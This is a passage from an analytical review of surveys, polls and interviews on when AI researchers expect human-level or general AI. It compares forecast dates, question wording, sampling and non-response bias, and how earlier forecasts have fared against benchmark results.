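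Grace also mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10% of non-respondents didn't take part because of their opinions, a figure she thinks is probably too high. If it were right, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, a view held by half of respondents would be held by between 46% and 54% of everyone invited. That range is far narrower than 7.5% to 92.5%, but it depends on the poll and a generous assumption. A better test would be to pick a few hundred non-respondents at random and keep contacting them until most had answered.

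### How the milestone forecasts have turned out

The accuracy of the forecasts is hard to check. Grace and colleagues don't give dates on which the milestones were met, and some forecasts are almost impossible to refute because they concern what a leading lab could do, whether or not it has done it. A demonstration shows that a task was feasible by then, but the lack of one may only mean that no lab tried.

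Of the 18 tasks that the team asked about in 2016 and again later, 15 had moved to later dates by the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Respondents also gave later dates for truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople. These changes make the 2016 forecasts look too early, but part of the shift is automatic, because the team kept asking about every task from 2016, including any that AI might already have mastered, and respondents could only give future dates. A task that people in 2016 expected AI to master by 2021 was bound to get a later date in 2023, even if AI had mastered it on time.

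The 2016 respondents also gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025. It did not arrive by then, which is the expected result for nine out of ten forecasts made at 10%.

The 2023 forecasts for software and mathematics look too late. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports how well AI systems did on several tests as of the end of 2025. None of the tests exactly matches a survey milestone, but some are close enough to be informative.

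| Milestone in the 2023 survey | Date for a 50% chance | Nearest result since |
|---|---|---|
| Download and fine-tune a language model unaided | by 2028 | By the end of 2025, AI scored 1.13 on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems that includes fine-tuning, where human experts score 1 |
| Find and patch a security flaw in widely used software | by 2033 | By the end of 2025, AI solved 82% of Cybench, a set of professional cybersecurity contest tasks |
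| Research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper | 2042 | An automated pipeline's paper passed review at a workshop, where the standard is different |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 2045 | GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath in 2026 |

The fine-tuning forecast is the easiest to judge, and was probably at least two years too late. The others are harder to judge because contest tasks have planted flaws and FrontierMath problems have known answers, while the survey's milestones require finding flaws in real software and proving new theorems. Still, AI has come much closer to these milestones than one would expect if the forecast dates in the 2030s and 2040s were about right.

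Grace and colleagues describe another case in which AI improved quickly at mathematics. A yearly review of AI progress reported in April 2024 that AI still trailed people in competition mathematics. Three months later, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The 2016 forecasts for several practical jobs were probably too early, judging by how later respondents revised them, and the 2023 forecasts for code and mathematics were probably too late. Neither finding shows whether 2047 was too early or too late for HLMI, which requires machines to master both kinds of work.

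### Forecasts of a single year

Forecasts with a fixed deadline are much easier to score. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest asked people to predict AI's results for the end of that year, and 421 took part. It recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter, so they were not a sample of conference authors. Of those who took part, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected HLMI by 2030.

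Epoch AI compares the poll respondents' median forecasts with the actual results. The starting scores below include OpenAI's o3 model, whose scores became known while the poll was open.

| Test | Start | Forecast | Result | Predicted gain as a share of the actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
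| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |

The forecasts were almost exactly right on two tests, too low on two and too high on one. Epoch AI describes Cybench as the one real miss, but it wrote this when the OSWorld result was 66.3%. The later correction to 72.6% makes the OSWorld forecast look weaker too.

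The forecasters were less accurate about AI's real-world effects. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

The AI Futures Project, which helped to run the poll, notes in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that people who expected HLMI around 2030 were about right on the tests. It writes that this would "naively" suggest the world is on track for that date, but that people who expected HLMI later did about as well. According to Epoch AI, the people with later dates did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant.

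Two people can agree on next year's test scores and disagree by decades about when HLMI will arrive, because one of them doubts that high scores lead to machines that can do every task. We can't tell which of them is right from a year of good forecasts. The two organisers also describe HLMI differently. Epoch AI gives the broad definition that conference authors see, while the AI Futures Project limits it to cognitive tasks.

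### Whether conference authors are experts on timing

An accepted paper shows that someone can do AI research. Grace and colleagues argue that this makes authors some of the best-placed people to guess at AI's future, since they know the technology and have watched it develop. They add that the average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate even when most of them are poor.

Averaging forecasts reduces error only if the individual errors point in different directions. The two question formats produced dates 17 years apart even though each group had more than 800 people, so adding respondents does not remove an error that they share. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that experts in other subjects have often forecast poorly, and that there is no established method for judgements of this kind.

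Only 7.6% of respondents had thought a great deal about the timing of HLMI. This eases concerns about bias, but it also means that most of the sample had given the question no sustained attention. The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts seems to result from this, since someone who had worked through both definitions would probably have noticed that one implies the other.

Grace and colleagues found no significant difference in forecast dates by citation count or years in the field. If research experience improved people's judgement of timing, veterans would probably give different dates from newcomers. Each comparison included only about 210 to 230 people, so the study could have missed a modest effect, and newcomers and veterans may be equally good at forecasting. But the result doesn't support the idea that researchers with longer publication records make better forecasts.

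Practice at forecasting may help more. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third among the 421 people in the 2025 poll, and Peter Wildeford, a regular top forecaster, came 14th. This is weak evidence, because the poll had only 11 questions and many other entrants also followed AI closely.

A researcher can know which abilities AI still lacks but be bad at predicting when it will gain them. An answer of "fifty years" may mean only that she sees large gaps and has no idea how to close them, while "five years" may mean that she thinks the remaining work is mostly engineering. If so, her answer is useful as a report on the state of the technology, even if the forecast is poor. But a survey records the number and not the reasons, so nobody can tell a well-informed guess from a careless one.

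In her FAQ for AI Impacts, Grace argues that governments deciding whether to regulate AI or speed it up are already acting on some view of the future. She would prefer that they hear from thousands of fairly well-informed people than rely on unstated guesses. She doesn't claim that the results are very precise, and sees "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable".

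## Surveys that asked other questions or other groups

Machine-learning researchers may be good judges of whether their own methods can produce AGI even if they are poor at predicting when it will arrive. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked its community about those methods in a survey for a report on the future of the field. Other pollsters have asked whether AGI is inevitable, when AI will pass a Turing test, and what a panel of experts will one day say about AGI. Few of the answers can be compared directly with the predicted dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

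### Whether current methods lead to AGI

AAAI published its report in March 2025 (AAAI, 2025). Francesca Rossi, then AAAI's president, had worked on it with 24 experienced researchers since the summer of 2024, and they also surveyed AAAI's wider community. Of the 475 respondents, 67% were mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. Just over half (53%) were in North America, and about one in five was a student.

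The best-known question was whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI (quoted in O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought this "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The question covered everything AI researchers were building at the time, although The Decoder's headline mentions only language models.

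AAAI let respondents choose which topics to answer questions on, so the 76% may not describe all 475 of them. Slightly over 55% (about 260 people) chose reasoning, and 31% (about 147) chose embodied AI, meaning AI with a physical body. Most of the percentages in the ethics chapter are exact multiples of 1/160, so probably about 160 people answered those questions. If a similar number answered the AGI questions, the 76% comes from a couple of hundred people who chose that topic, and they may hold stronger views on AGI than those who skipped it.

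RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that 84% of respondents to the same survey thought neural networks alone would not be enough for AGI. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* describes the question as being about human-level intelligence and also reports that "the vast majority" said no. In AAAI's report, 61.8% thought human-level reasoning would need at least 50% symbolic techniques, which use explicit facts and logical rules, and 38.2% thought 25% or less would be enough.

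That forecast would be hard to score. AAAI points out that generative AI systems already use calculators and factual databases as tools. When a language model writes a proof and a proof checker verifies it, the combined system is almost entirely neural by size, but the symbolic part guarantees that the proof is right.

None of these answers gives a date for AGI. Suppose a researcher sees a 20% chance that scaling produces AGI by 2040, and a 50% chance that a method nobody has invented yet produces it by then. If the two are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, so she gives AGI a 60% chance by 2040. AAAI would count her among the 76% who doubt scaling, but her date would be earlier than the average in the AI Impacts survey. A colleague who is sure that scaling will work, but thinks it needs forty more years of cheaper chips, would not be among the 76%, and his date would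 be later than the average.

The models of 2026 have not settled whether the 76% were right. Those respondents answered well over a year before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and "current approaches" were already changing at the time. AAAI's report describes "large reasoning models" as active research into the weaknesses of earlier systems. If a company adds reasoning training, tools and memory to a language model of 2024, researchers will disagree about whether the result is a scaled-up current approach or a new one.

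Astra's results can also support either side. A doubter from the AAAI survey might take its mathematics scores as a sign that the methods went further than she expected, or its much lower score on automated work as confirmation of her doubts. The 76% is good evidence of what a group of mostly academic researchers believed in the winter of 2024–25, but weak evidence about what today's systems can become. Anyone who quotes it for that second purpose in late 2026 should at least give its date.

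### Whether AGI is inevitable

Doubts about scaling imply little about AGI itself, as another survey from the same period shows. In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London surveyed people who had posted AI papers on a preprint site since 2020. Of the 4,260 whose answers they analysed, 51% agreed that AGI "is inevitable", 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither.

If that 51% and AAAI's 76% applied to the same population, at least 27% of it would doubt that scaling leads to AGI but still think AGI is bound to come (76 + 51 − 100 = 27). The samples differ, so this only shows that the two results are compatible.

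The word "inevitable" makes the answers hard to interpret, because someone who expects AGI in 2300 can agree, while someone who gives it a 90% chance by 2035 can disagree on the grounds that 90% is not certainty. O'Donovan and colleagues also did not define AGI, and they warn that the answers depend on what each respondent took it to mean.

The researchers emailed 99,516 authors and report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the number who started the survey, but their analysis includes only 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. With so few responses, the limits used earlier for the AI Impacts survey are almost useless, because the true share who think AGI is inevitable could be anything from 2% to 98%.

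O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for asking researchers to forecast at all. They argue that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how varied and uncertain their views are. The first complaint is fair, since most respondents had given little thought to timing. The second is less convincing, because AI Impacts collects three points on each person's probability curve, which record uncertainty in much more detail than a box marked "agree".

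They asked an open question about what one thing most worried people about AI, which AI Impacts cannot learn from dates, and coded 3,718 answers by hand. Only about 3% named existential risk. Among researchers who did not think AGI was inevitable, 10% worried most about hype, compared with 2% of those who did. The two groups seem to disagree about AI's current problems as well as its future.

### Polls at conferences, 2006 to 2011

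In an informal poll at AI@50, a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, participants predicted when, if ever, computers would "simulate every aspect of human intelligence". According to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, 41% said it would take more than 50 years and another 41% said it would never happen.

The poll deserves little weight. Nobody seems to know how many people took part, and AI Impacts relays researcher Luke Muehlhauser's warning that many participants were probably college students. Some may also have thought the question was partly about consciousness.

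People at conferences devoted to AGI gave much earlier dates. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014) summarises a study of 21 attendees of the 2009 AGI conference, 17 of whom were active in AI research. Their median dates for AI passing a Turing test were 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. The organisers seem to have meant a test of ordinary conversation. When attendees asked about the test, the organisers encouraged them to imagine one lasting an hour, since a chatbot might fool a judge for five minutes.

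The attendees changed their predicted dates by only a few years when asked to imagine $100 billion in extra funding. (Because of a typo, some imagined $1 billion.) Apparently they thought AI lacked ideas more than money. A strong majority also expected "integrative designs", which combine several techniques, to matter more than any single approach. So this group predicted early dates without much faith in the kind of single-method scaling that came to dominate the field.

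Two years later, James Barrat and Ben Goertzel surveyed people at AGI-11 by email. *AGI-11 survey* (Mills, 2018) reports that 60 responded, out of more than 200 registrations. Nearly half believed that AGI, by their own definition, would arrive before 2030, and nearly 90% believed it would before 2100.

At AI@50, 82% of respondents put human-level AI after 2056 or ruled it out, while five years later nearly half of respondents at an AGI meeting put it before 2030. Part of the difference must come from the questions. The AI@50 question asked about "every aspect of human intelligence", which is about as strict as a threshold can be, while the later one let respondents set their own threshold with the words "however I define it". AGI-09 attendees were estimating when AI would pass a conversation test, which is much easier than doing every job.

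Still, the choice of conference probably makes a difference. AI Impacts notes that AGI-09 attendees were probably "highly selected for being optimistic" about timing. A researcher who thinks AGI is two hundred years away has little reason to attend a conference about building it. In 2016, authors at NeurIPS and ICML gave even odds of HLMI by 2061, two decades after the AGI-09 date. By December 2024, the date from authors at the general conferences was 2042, close to the date AGI-09 attendees had given for a lower threshold.

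### A survey that asked the same people twice

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to repeating the AI Impacts survey independently. In autumn 2019 the team wrote to all 2,652 researchers with papers at the 2018 ICML and NeurIPS conferences, and 524 responded (20%). A technical error had left questions out of some copies, so the team sent a corrected version in March 2020. They could use forecasts from 296 people.

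The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance by 2060 of "human-level machine intelligence", defined as machines collectively doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That should be easier than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Yet Zhang and colleagues got almost the same date for HLMI, 2058, when they reanalysed the 2016 answers with their own method, which takes the median of the individual curves' parameters instead of averaging probabilities.

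Researchers may respond to the general idea of human-level AI and hardly notice the details of a definition. Or they may have become more pessimistic since 2016, and the easier definition hid the change.

Zhang and colleagues have some evidence for the second reading. They also wrote to all 352 respondents from 2016 and gave them the original HLMI definition. They could match 49 people across the two surveys, and that group's forecast for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076. No other survey in this field had compared the same people over time, which removes any effect of a changing sample. But the group was small, and the shift was not statistically significant.

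Respondents in 2019 were more optimistic about several nearer-term tasks than those in 2016. The date by which they gave AI even odds of writing a *New York Times* bestseller was 2034, compared with 2059 in the earlier survey. The reverse happened between 2022 and 2023, when the HLMI date moved much earlier and most dates for single tasks barely changed. Researchers' forecasts for single tasks seem only loosely connected to their forecasts for HLMI.

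Zhang and colleagues found the same effect of question format as AI Impacts. People asked to name years for given probabilities gave timelines 57% shorter than people asked to name probabilities for given years. Because a separate team found this using a different definition, it is unlikely to be a quirk of the AI Impacts questionnaire.

### What researchers think their colleagues believe

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced language models. The survey ran in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. The analysis covered 327 people with at least two recent papers at the field's main venues, about 5% of everyone who qualified. The researchers recruited participants partly through Twitter, and Americans were heavily over-represented.

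Of those who took a side, 57% agreed that recent large-scale models were significant steps towards AGI, and 58% agreed that AGI should be a priority for NLP researchers. Michael and colleagues deliberately left AGI undefined and asked people to answer according to how the community *should* use the term. 73% thought that automation by AI could plausibly change society this century on at least the scale of the industrial revolution, and 23% of respondents thought this but did not consider AGI an important concern.

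Unusually, respondents also guessed how many of their colleagues would agree with each statement. They guessed well on AGI, knowing that the field was split, but were far off on scaling. On average, they expected 47% to agree that established techniques, given all the computing power and data that might exist this century, would solve any important practical problem in NLP, but only 17% did. Michael and colleagues found no larger error in the survey.

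Enthusiasts for scale were probably more visible than their numbers warranted, on social media and in widely cited papers. A researcher who returns from NeurIPS saying that "everyone there" thinks AGI is close may be describing the most vocal tenth of the people she met. The 5% of respondents who were "completely confident" in their guesses had the largest average error of any group.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

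Guesses about colleagues matter a good deal for the newest of these surveys, because it depends on them. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make forecasts, runs monthly surveys of a standing group called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Conference researchers are a minority of it. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered in August and September 2025:

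- 97 research staff at policy think tanks
- 63 computer scientists
- 60 economists
- 57 people from industry

The institute also asks superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions) and members of the public. That round included 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Its article *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system has to do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote gives a different definition, in which AI has to beat "the top human performance" on most non-physical work.

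Panelists first estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. Panelists then estimated the year this would happen, assuming it does. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Including it lowers the experts' chance by 2050 from 50% to 40% (80% of 50%). Their overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so around 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from two questions, but it compares more fairly with the AI Impacts dates, which don't assume that it will happen at all.

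Even the earlier date, 2050, is later than the conference authors' 2042 for HLMI, although LEAP's AGI excludes all physical work, which HLMI includes, and the LEAP experts had seen another sixteen months of progress. The LEAP experts may be more cautious, since most of them are not computer scientists. The 90th-percentile standard is also demanding, and a majority of the panel might take years to agree that a system had met it.

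The institute also asked the same panel how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a ten-level scale of technologies, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 9 or above. Their chance of AGI by 2039, calculated as before, is about 20%. They therefore seem to think AI is more likely to change the world as much as farming did than to be called AGI by a majority of them. Among experts who answered the question twice, nine months apart, the average forecast rose from level 7.86 to 8.06.

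Experts still disagree a great deal. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute about half of the variation in expert forecasts to differences between people and half to each person's own uncertainty. They add that the vast majority of the forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' claims that superintelligence is imminent.

Forecasts for 2050 can't be checked yet, but one near-term forecast from the spring already looks too cautious. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do unaided, estimates how long a software task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's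 Mythos model.

The median expert also expected the figure to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes less than one and a half doublings, so even at one doubling a year, the figure would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. The experts apparently either expected a marked slowdown or had not done the arithmetic.

### Forecasts of what the panel will say

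*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, an online essay from November 2025, criticizes how the institute reported a question from LEAP's first survey. The institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and reported that experts gave the rapid one a 23% chance. The survey had actually asked experts "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. The 23% was therefore a forecast of the panel's vote, which the institute had presented as the probability of rapid progress.

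The difference matters because two panelists can give the same answer even if one thinks rapid progress is four times as likely as the other does. In an invented example, Dana thinks there is a 20% chance that the world will fit the rapid scenario. She expects 95% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it does and 5% if it doesn't, so her answer is 0.20 × 95% + 0.80 × 5% = 23%. Eli thinks the chance is only 5%, but he trusts the panel less. He expects 80% to choose "rapid" if the world fits the scenario and 20% if it doesn't, so his answer is 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20% = 23%.

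Another problem is that panelists asked for the "best match" have to choose one of three descriptions, even if none is close to what they expect. The essay's author objects that even the slow scenario describes something close to AGI, so anyone who expects AI to stall has to choose a description they consider far too ambitious.

Murphy, who works at the institute, agreed that the results should include the words "best matching". He defended the rest of the design, saying that the panel could understand the question and that other questions in the survey covered more extreme possibilities. The institute then changed its report. According to a reader's comment under the institute's post *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the report now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that AI "most closely mirrors" the rapid scenario. This wording is accurate, but most readers will find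 it hard to interpret.

The 2026 AGI question also depends on the panel's verdict, but it is better designed. It asks for the probability that a majority of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which is close to the probability of AGI if the panel can recognise AGI when it appears. There is no accepted test, so somebody has to decide whether AGI exists before anyone can score the forecast. A panel is a reasonable choice, although few of its present members will be able to vote in 2099. The text of the institute's article explains the condition properly, but the heading says only that most experts "expect “AGI” before 2100", the same kind of shortcut the institute had corrected a few months earlier.

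Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, put a similar question to experts in autumn 2023. In its report, *Thoughts on artificial general intelligence*, 45% of 231 respondents thought it likely that there would be scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had been achieved, and 49% thought it unlikely. The 45% isn't directly comparable with the LEAP experts' figure of about 20% by 2039, because the first is the share of people who thought the outcome likely and the second is a probability. If everyone in a group gave a 40% chance, the share who thought it likely would be 0%.

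### Which answers can be compared

A dash in the table's last column means that no other row has a similar enough question. The HLMI rows for 2016 and December 2024 come from the AI Impacts surveys, and the row on 49 recontacted authors comes from Zhang and colleagues.

| Group | Asked | Question | Answer | Comparable with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI@50 participants | 2006 | When will computers simulate every aspect of human intelligence? | 41% in more than 50 years, 41% never | – |
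| 21 AGI-09 attendees | 2009 | When will AI pass a Turing test? | 50% chance by 2040 | – |
| 60 AGI-11 attendees | 2011 | When will AGI, by your own definition, arrive? | Nearly half before 2030 | – |
| NeurIPS and ICML authors | 2016 | When will HLMI exist? | 50% chance by 2061 | HLMI in 2024; roughly with 2019 |
| NeurIPS and ICML authors | 2019–20 | When will machines beat the median worker at over 90% of paid tasks? | 50% chance by 2060 | Roughly with HLMI in 2016 and 2024 |
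| 49 authors from the 2016 survey | 2016 and 2019 | When will HLMI exist? | 50% chance by 2062, then by 2076 | The two dates with each other |
| NLP authors | 2022 | Will scaling solve any important NLP problem? | 17% agree | AAAI, for the direction only |
| Experts canvassed by Imagining the Digital Future | Autumn 2023 | Will there be scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI exists? | 45% likely, 49% unlikely | – |
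| Authors of AI preprints | June–July 2024 | Is AGI inevitable? | 51% agree, 24% disagree | – |
| AAAI community | 2024–25 | Will scaling current approaches produce AGI? | 76% unlikely or very unlikely | NLP authors, for the direction only |
| Authors at six venues | December 2024 | When will HLMI exist? | 50% chance by 2042 | HLMI in 2016; roughly with 2019 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Will most of the panel agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so when? | 80% chance; median year 2050 | LEAP superforecasters |
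| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 80% chance; median year 2047 | LEAP experts |

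## Short polls and long interviews with conference researchers

At NeurIPS in 2024, the AI researcher Leo Gao asked passers-by in the conference hall what AGI stands for, and only 24 of 38 (63%) could tell him. Some of the surveys in the last section used the term without defining it, which assumes that researchers know it.

### What the letters stand for

Gao writes in *My hobby* (2026) that he and some friends argued, on a walk near San Francisco, about how unusual their circle was for thinking so much about AGI. He claimed that half the people at NeurIPS wouldn't know what AGI is, and went there to find out.

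He told people that he wanted to settle a bet, then asked "do you know what AGI stands for?" If they said yes, he asked them for the words. He avoided asking what AGI *means* so that nobody had to defend a definition. Most of those who didn't know said no, but a few guessed "artificial generative intelligence", and one suggested "Amazon general intelligence".

When Gao posted the result online, several readers found it hard to believe. One suggested that researchers who regard AGI as a buzzword had refused to cooperate. Another noted that OpenAI and DeepMind have published at NeurIPS for years while talking openly about AGI, and thought people who dislike the term might have walked away. Gao replied that those who said no had seemed confused, not dismissive. Only two people said yes and then left without saying what AGI stands for, and he excluded them from the count. Including them would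 make the result 65% if both knew and 60% if neither did. Several others refused to answer, though he says this was rare.

Readers also asked whether Chinese or Indian researchers might know AGI by another name. Gao thought this very unlikely, because nearly all machine-learning papers are in English and researchers tend to keep the English technical terms when they speak their own language. But he couldn't check, because he hadn't recorded where anyone came from. His argument is also weaker for AGI than for terms that are common in technical papers, since researchers may come across AGI mainly in the news.

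With only 38 answers, chance matters a good deal. Suppose a share q of the people Gao might have stopped knew the term. In about 95% of samples of 38, the share of correct answers would be no further from q than

1.96 · √(q(1 − q)/38)

The 95% interval contains every value of q for which Gao's 63.2% is within this margin. It runs from roughly 47% to 77%, because the margin is 15.9 points at q = 47.3% and 13.5 points at q = 76.6%, just enough in each case to reach 63.2%. The interval includes 50%, so the poll doesn't refute Gao's original claim. If exactly half of attendees had known the term, about 7% of such polls would still have had at least 24 correct answers out of 38.

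Gao repeated the poll at NeurIPS 2025 with 115 people. The larger sample would narrow the margin of error from about 15 points to about nine if a similar share knew the term.

The interval doesn't cover errors from who was in the hall or who agreed to stop and talk. Gao always had someone with him, and noticed that people's enthusiasm varied depending on who it was. He also spoke to attendees, who may know less about AI than authors do.

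The result is easy to exaggerate. An attendee wrote in *My trip to NeurIPS 2025* that "apparently few people at NeurIPS even know what AGI stands for", but nearly two-thirds of respondents knew in the 2024 poll. The poll also measured only familiarity with the term. Researchers who have never learned the acronym may still expect machines to outdo them at everything within ten years, and some who know it may think the idea is nonsense. Surveys should therefore define the threshold they ask about, as AI Impacts does with high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), because people asked only whether "AGI" is inevitable may be guessing what it refers to.

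### Twenty-one estimates of catastrophe

At ICLR 2025, Gao asked 21 people for their "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. The median was 10% and the mean was 18.7%.

He could use the answer to settle a question he had posted on a prediction site, *What will be the average P(doom) of AI researchers in 2025?* Only a survey about AI-caused extinction could settle it. He put the existing figure at 5–10% and said that he might ask random people at a conference if nobody else ran a survey. In January 2026 he announced that he would use the mean from his own survey unless someone showed him another survey soon.

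A few high answers must have pulled that mean up. The median of the 21 answers was 10%, so the 11 lowest add up to at most 110 percentage points. All 21 add up to about 393, so the ten highest average at least 28%. One person answering 90% instead of 10% would raise the mean by almost four points.

Gao's figures almost match those from the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, in which the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%. This is mildly reassuring about non-response bias, since he approached people who hadn't chosen to open an email about the future of AI. But the closeness of the match is partly luck. If individual answers typically differ from the mean by 20 points (a guess), the mean of a sample of 21 could easily be nine points off the true mean. AI Impacts also asked about outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power, so the two questions may have differed.

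No similar poll from a 2026 conference seems to be public.

### Vael Gates's interviews in 2022

Gao's polls didn't record reasons, so nobody can tell whether two people who said 10% were worried about the same thing. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, had collected reasons three years earlier by interviewing 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. According to the project's site, *Interviews*, 92 were chosen at random from submissions to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and the other five were recommended. Gates first released 11 of the transcripts, in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*. For those interviews, Gates emailed researchers without prior contact, paid them for their time, and spoke with them over Zoom for 40 to 60 minutes.

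The invitation didn't mention AI safety, so it should not have attracted only people who worry about it. But Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of the conference sample responded, and thought that those who did were unusually sociable, wanted to help or wanted the money. The interviewees were therefore not a random sample, even though the list of names was random.

Gates described AI that could replace people in every current job, including chief executives and scientists, and asked whether it would ever exist and, if so, when. At some point in the conversation, 73 people said it would and 30 said it wouldn't, including nine who said both. A survey would have recorded only one answer from each of the nine.

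Many interviewees also gave more than one date. For part of the analysis, Gates's team assigned each person to a single group. They put anyone who had expressed great uncertainty in "wide range" and grouped everyone else by the earliest date they had mentioned.

| When AI could replace people in every job | Interviewees |
|---|---|
| Within 50 years | 19 |
| In 50 to 200 years | 24 |
| In more than 200 years | 9 |
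| A very wide range | 20 |
| Never | 21 |
| No usable answer | 4 |

These researchers sound much more sceptical than the ones AI Impacts surveyed that summer. Taken together, authors from the same two conferences gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2060, then 38 years away. Even if everyone in the "wide range" group leaned towards an early date, only 39 of Gates's 97 interviewees would have expected such AI within 50 years. The difference may come partly from the method, since the curves that AI Impacts fits cannot represent an answer of "never".

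The people who said "never" most often explained that they couldn't see such AI coming out of current progress. Their answer was therefore largely a judgement of the technology of early 2022, rather than a belief about what machines can be, and they should be willing to reconsider it when the technology improves. ChatGPT came out later that year, and the HLMI date in the next AI Impacts survey was much earlier. People like Gates's doubters could have caused that shift by changing their minds, though nobody has shown that they did.

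Gates also asked about the argument that highly intelligent systems will be dangerous because they will pursue something slightly different from what their designers intended. Fifty-five people called it valid at some point. Those who rejected it often expected ordinary development to solve the problem, or thought that testing would catch dangerous systems before release. Some objected that people don't reliably do what others intend either.

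When Gates's team followed up with the interviewees five or six months later, 51% said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Before asking about timing in the interviews, Gates had given a short history of rapid progress since 2012, which may have nudged some people towards saying that such AI would come.

The team's counts are rough. Gates skipped some questions when an interviewee seemed uninterested, and one person sorted most of the answers into categories, without a systematic second check. The transcripts, which 83 people agreed to share, are more useful than the percentages.

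### Interviews about automating AI research

A newer set of interviews includes researchers at the leading AI companies, whom the AI Impacts survey probably misses. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on 25 interviews from August and September 2025. Seven interviewees worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, and four more had left such companies. Nine were academics, including five PhD students. Three worked elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits.

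The team invited 182 people and found its 25 interviewees in three ways:

- Seven came from a literature search for terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion".
- Eight came from workshops at NeurIPS and ICLR on subjects such as AI for code and self-improving models.
- Ten came from professional contacts and from other interviewees, whom the team had asked to suggest people who might disagree with them.

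Field and colleagues sought out people who had written about the subject. This is a sensible way to find developed views, but it means the counts can't be used to estimate shares of the field. They report that 20 of the 25 interviewees called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The formula from Gao's poll assumes a random sample, so the interval it gives for this result, 61% to 91%, doesn't apply to the field as a whole. One PhD student among the interviewees doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem at all.

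Other details of the method also weaken the counts. Severin Field developed the categories alone, so nobody measured whether a second reader would have sorted the answers the same way. To chart who held which position, the team had Anthropic's Claude read each transcript and classify the speaker's view.

Each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes and followed 14 core questions. The interviewer asked how AI would speed up AI research, whether companies would release such systems or keep them in-house, what could go wrong and what should be done. The questions did not include whether AGI had arrived. The interviewer described the systems under discussion as "able to meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models", a low standard that a good coding assistant might already meet. The definition of an intelligence explosion was much stricter. It required each AI to develop a better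 one faster than the last, until the process no longer needed people.

### Where the interviewees agreed and where they split

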